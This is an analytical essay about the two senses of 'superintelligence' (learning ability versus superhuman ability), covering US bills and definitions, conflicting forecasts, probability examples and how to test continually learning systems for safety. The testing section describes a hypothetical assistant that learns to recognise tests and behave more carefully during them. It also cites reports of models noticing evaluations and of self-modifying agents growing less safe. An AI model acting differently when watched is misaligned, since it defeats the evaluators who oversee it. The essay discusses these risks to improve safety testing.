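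In September, the bill to ban artificial superintelligence was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House sponsors, wants her party to make a ban a priority from the first day.

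Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027 and could then change the definition. Trump opposes such restrictions, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, many more than the Democrats have.

### Four systems under each text

The table applies these definitions to a spam filter that retrains every night, a current frontier model with frozen weights, a continually learning worker on its first day, and a frozen system that outperforms all experts in nearly every field. The frontier model and the last system are each assumed to have taken more than 10^25 operations to train, and the other two far fewer.

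| Text and term | Spam filter | Current frontier model | Learning worker, first day | System beyond all experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434, "Super Intelligence" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2019 defence act, AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban bill's press release, superintelligence | No | Depends on the comparison class | No | Yes |
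| Ban bill's summary, superintelligence | No | Arguably | Perhaps, if learning is an easy modification | Yes |
| House ban bill, advanced AI system | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| S. 2938, superintelligence | No | Arguably | Perhaps, if learning is an easy modification | Doubtful, unless adding a memory is easy |

The first three texts cover all four systems. This suits their purpose, because a general AI law needs a broad category and can set stricter rules for particular uses. But it also means the official US sense of "Super Intelligence" covers both a spam filter and a machine that outperforms every expert, without separating them.

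The learning worker's results could change without anyone releasing a new version. On its first day it would be exempt from the pause and, under the press release's definition, from the ban. If it learned one occupation after another, it might exceed people in most domains within a few years and become illegal, perhaps without reaching the computing threshold. Some of the bill's criminal penalties apply only to people who break the law recklessly. A court might then have to decide whether the owner was reckless to let the system keep learning without testing its abilities.

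## Errors that follow when the meanings are mixed

Headlines, interviews and forecasts, unlike statutes, don't have to define their terms, so "superintelligence" can change meaning during an argument and make an invalid argument look valid. Philosophers call this equivocation. Published examples are rarely as crude as the errors they resemble, and the people who made them often have a possible reply.

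### From beating experts to learning any job

Suppose an AI system scores above the best accountants, lawyers and chemists, and its owner concludes that it can learn any job. This would be a reasonable guess about a person, but what a machine like the Expert has already learned doesn't show that it can learn something new.

Sutskever suspects that developers also train models for the tests, mostly without meaning to. The teams that create reinforcement learning exercises at these companies take ideas from the benchmarks they want the next model to do well on. Patel said that models were obviously better than the average human at language, mathematics and coding, but asked whether they were better at learning.

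A forecast by Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, comes close to the faulty inference. According to UNIAN's *Доведеться жити на виплати*, a Ukrainian news report, he expects AI to surpass the world's best experts in almost every field, and almost everyone to permanently lose the ability to find work. Whether that loss is permanent depends on learning, because new kinds of work will presumably appear after AI has surpassed the experts in today's fields, and people could do that work unless AI learned it too.

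Lin could reply, perhaps rightly, that developers would keep training new models for the new jobs, but the conclusion would then depend on how quickly they did so as well as on how the models score. He does expect a delay between AI mastering most tasks and mass layoffs, though he attributes it to a lack of infrastructure and robots. UNIAN also cites research by Anthropic's economists, who found that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics but that people used them for only 33%. The gap probably has several causes, and one may be that a model can do a task in general without having learned how a particular workplace does it.

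### From learning to being beyond human

The opposite error is to assume that a system is superhuman because it learns from experience. Patel described Sutskever's learner twice, about half an hour apart, in ways that make this mistake easy. In the first description, the system is superintelligent when it starts learning, and in the second, it becomes superhuman only later. A listener who combines them could conclude that the system is superhuman from its first day, which Patel didn't say in either description.

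The measure that Goldfeder and colleagues propose for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) covers only speed, so it allows the same mistake. A system that reached a beginner's level at every new game within a minute but never improved after that could do well on the measure without meeting the definition.

### Dismissing results because the weights are frozen

A sceptic may dismiss a model's results because its weights are frozen. This can involve a change of meaning from "its weights don't change" to "it doesn't learn". Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, use "continual learning" to include in-context learning and stored notes, both of which are possible with frozen weights.

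The second error is to conclude that a model isn't very able because it doesn't learn. A mathematical proof is equally valid whether or not the model that found it retains it. Frozen weights are irrelevant to the claim that a model outperforms every mathematician, though they matter a great deal to the claim that it learns mathematics better than any student.

Goldfeder and colleagues come closest to this error when they write that any evaluation based on a checklist of fixed competencies "misses the point of SAI". They are right about SAI, which they define by adaptation, but it would be a mistake to conclude that such tests are worthless for judging ability or danger.

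### From self-improvement to superintelligence

AI that improves AI might eventually produce a superintelligence in the ability sense, but it doesn't have to be one already. Published arguments that infer superintelligence from AI improving AI usually place it in the near future rather than the present. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports in its headline that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, and its summary attributes this to AI speeding up research, "potentially creating a runaway loop".

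In *2027*, the anonymous newsletter writer therandomarchivist announces that AIs "are about to become superintelligent", adding that this doesn't mean superintelligent by executive order. Part of the evidence is a remark by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that the company was starting recursive self-improvement. Brin explained that researchers and models were working together on the next models. Here, self-improvement means that people and one model improve a different model, and the remark doesn't show how able either model is.

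In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi calls an AI that can fully automate AI research a "superintelligence". He then says it would quickly lead to "a traditional ASI", so he knows these are different milestones. Naming the domain, as Bostrom does, would help here, because an AI research superintelligence could still be poor at law or medicine.

The post also quotes a forecaster's summary of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. These estimates are about the speed of progress. If a series of models has reached a score of 40, where the best human scores 100, and gains 10 points a year, doubling that rate would bring it to 100 in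 three years instead of six, but its score today would still be 40.

### Forecasts of different events

In November 2025, Patel asked Sutskever when to expect a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever said "I think like 5 to 20" and confirmed that he meant years, which gives a range from late 2030 to late 2045. But Patel had asked about two events, the arrival of the learner and the point when it becomes superhuman, and the answer could refer to either. Sutskever also gave no probability, so it is unclear how surprised he would be if neither had happened by 2045.

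Forecasts of superintelligence in the ability sense now tend to give much earlier dates. In its November 2026 update, quoted by thezvi, the AI Futures Project says a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that could take over AI research, will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Its forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. thezvi puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

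NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports an October 2026 forecast by Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. Turner also said that models were already "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, so he used the word both for a future system and for present models' ability in one field. Lin personally forecasts that superhuman AI could appear within 15 months.

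The AI Futures Project also forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could make that choice even if the AI couldn't do any other job.

An older survey of 2,778 AI researchers, from October 2023, shows how much a forecast depends on the event chosen. According to Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but the same chance that all occupations could be automated only by 2116. This 69-year gap is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. Vive USA's suggestion that jobs needn't disappear as soon as machines can do them doesn't resolve this, because the second forecast was about when full automation would be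 technically possible. The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result | Late 2030 to late 2045 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
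| Turner, October 2026 | Superintelligence, which NDTV explains as surpassing people across a broad range of tasks | Possibly by October 2027 to April 2028 |
| Lin, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | Possibly by February 2028 |
| Researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform people at all tasks | 50% by 2047 |
| Researchers, October 2023 | Full automation of all occupations is possible | 50% by 2116 |

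These dates are for different kinds of system, so they aren't directly comparable. If a frozen system automated white-collar work in 2027 and a human-like learner arrived in 2035, both forecasts would have been largely accurate. The gap of almost three years between the end of 2027 and Sutskever's earliest date therefore doesn't show that he and the AI Futures Project disagree.

Some of the disagreement is probably real, however. Sutskever told Patel that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out", whereas the AI Futures Project expects progress to speed up. He said this a year before the METR report and may have changed his mind since. The simplest way to find out how much they disagree would be to ask each for the probability of both events by the same date.

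### How the same beliefs produce 40% and 26%

Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 40% chance of a superior learner by 2030. If one exists, they give a 50% chance that some AI will have superhuman ability by then, and if not, they give a 10% chance. Their overall probability of superhuman ability is:

(0.40 × 0.50) + (0.60 × 0.10) = 0.26

| By 2030 | Superhuman ability | No superhuman ability | Total |
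|---|---|---|---|
| Superior learner | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| No superior learner | 6% | 54% | 60% |
| Total | 26% | 74% | 100% |

A journalist asks two forecasters with the same beliefs for the probability of superintelligence by 2030. The first takes the word to mean the capacity to learn from new data and says 40%. The second takes it to mean ability far beyond human and says 26%. The journalist reports that the experts disagree, though they differ only in how they define the word. A third forecaster with the same beliefs would say 20% if the word required both properties, and a fourth would say 46% if either was enough. Averaging the first two answers gives 33%, which isn't the probability of any of these events.

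The same news can also change the two numbers by different amounts. If a research breakthrough raised the chance of a superior learner from 40% to 60%, and nothing else changed, the chance of superhuman ability would rise only from 26% to 34%. The first forecaster would raise their estimate by 20 percentage points and the second by 8, so the second might seem stubborn.

Scoring the forecasts afterwards could be unfair too. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that in 2030 a superior learner exists but no AI has superhuman ability. If each forecaster is judged by their own definition, the first scores 0.36 and the second about 0.07. The second looks much more accurate, even though both believed the same things.

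### Why tests before release suit frozen models better

Confusing the two senses can also lead evaluators to run the wrong safety tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that users of a frozen model get the same model evaluators tested, so the results stay valid until developers replace it.

The article contrasts this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot might learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them legitimately. It might also learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often. Or it might learn to recognise tests and be more careful during them. None of this requires an attacker, and CodeBot keeps updating the same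 weights that store its safety training.

For example, suppose CodeBot complies with 0.2% of harmful requests in a test before release, and the limit is 1%. If its compliance rate then rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it reaches the limit after eight weeks and 2.8% after 26. A frozen copy would still comply with about 0.2% of the same requests.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives some experimental evidence that safety can decay in this way. It reports that agents built on leading language models became less safe as they changed themselves, whether the changes were to the model or to their memory, tools or workflow. So a developer can't avoid the problem just by freezing the weights. But notes are easier to repair than weights. The Oxford article points out that a developer can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

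Comparing a system that learns with one that doesn't can show whether learning caused a failure. *SEABench* (2026) lets an agent adapt during a series of tasks, switches adaptation off, and then gives the agent safety tests. If the agent fails because of its earlier changes, and an agent that didn't adapt passes, the benchmark attributes the failure to adaptation.

Evaluators could repeat their tests after every change. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) says each step needs an assessment because safety is "not a one-off certification", but *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) warns that current methods are too expensive to use continually. If a million users each had their own copy of a system that changed every day, and each test took one hour on one computer, testing every copy daily would occupy almost 42,000 computers around the clock.

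Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose putting a learning system through long simulated histories before release. Evaluators would pause its learning at intervals, test it, and use the results to train a monitor that predicts how released copies will change. This may not work if small differences in experience lead to very different behaviour. Evaluators could confirm this problem by finding one pair of copies that diverge, but they could not rule it out however many copies behaved well.

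Realistic histories are also hard to create. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that evaluators could fabricate a large memory for a system but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that a robot that chooses its own experiences may get a misleadingly high score on a fixed benchmark if it avoids situations in which it is likely to fail.

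Tests before release aren't fully reliable for frozen models either. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, the usual tests may correlate poorly with behaviour in use, partly because they rely on unusual prompts and models sometimes realise they are being tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases at one stage of training and over 20% later.

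*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, goes further and denies that fixed systems are a safer alternative. Testers can examine them exhaustively, but the systems get worse as the world changes unless people intervene. This is a good reason to keep testing fixed systems after release. It doesn't make learning systems easier to test, because they face the same changing world and their own behavior changes too.

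### A dangerous model that never changes

Someone who accepts only the learning sense might conclude that a frozen model can't be a superintelligence and so needs less attention. But a model's abilities may be dangerous from its first day. In the invented example below, each system gets a score for dangerous ability. The test before release blocks any system that scores above 70, and an alarm goes off if a score later rises by 10 points or more.

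| System | At release | After six months | Test before release | Alarm for learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 85 | 85 | Blocks it | Stays silent |
| Learning | 20 | 80 | Lets it through | Goes off |

The alarm alone would miss the more dangerous of the two systems. It would also miss most current risks, since the Oxford article said in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. It could also go off needlessly, because learning after release might add dangerous abilities or, as Lawfare observes, little more than better memory of users and their needs.

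Evaluators therefore need to test both a system's level of ability and how it changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly say that any snapshot of a learning system raises the same concerns as a frozen one. A learning system can do every dangerous thing that a frozen model with the same weights can do.

Even a test on the day before release can come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares such tests with crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main risk is to the customer. An AI model can harm people who never use it, for instance if someone steals it from the developer. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, as saying, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Some evaluators now want to test models during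 training, which would work equally well for frozen and learning systems.

### If both properties arrive together

The ambiguity might be harmless if a superior learner would soon become superhumanly able and a superhumanly able system would soon build a superior learner. The arguments for both claims have gaps, though both could still be true.

If they are, the two forecasters will nearly agree. Suppose the chance of superhuman ability by 2030 is 90% with a superior learner and 5% without one. The overall chance is then 39%, almost the same as the 40% chance of a superior learner. So the objection is right about forecasts if superhuman ability is almost certain with a superior learner and very unlikely without one.

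A delay alone could keep the first probability low. Suppose the learner is equally likely to arrive at any time in the four years before the deadline, and always takes two years to become superhuman. Half of the possible arrival dates would then be too late, which gives the 50% in the original example. With a three-month delay, the figure would be about 94%. But even that delay would matter for safety, because a system tested on the day of its release couldn't yet do much.

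Testing each new generation of models on both properties could provide evidence for the objection. Evaluators would measure how many domains a model leads in and how much it learns and retains over several months of work. If the two results rose together across several generations and companies, it would be reasonable to expect them to cross the human level at about the same time. Developers could also test merging directly by training copies of one learner in 20 different jobs, combining what they had learned, and checking whether the combined model beat the best human in all 20.

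The evidence so far is mixed. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose rapidly during 2026, which suggests that frontier models are getting better at learning within a session as their other abilities improve. But lasting learning still lags well behind ability in some fields. These models can already solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades, even though their weights mostly stay frozen during use.
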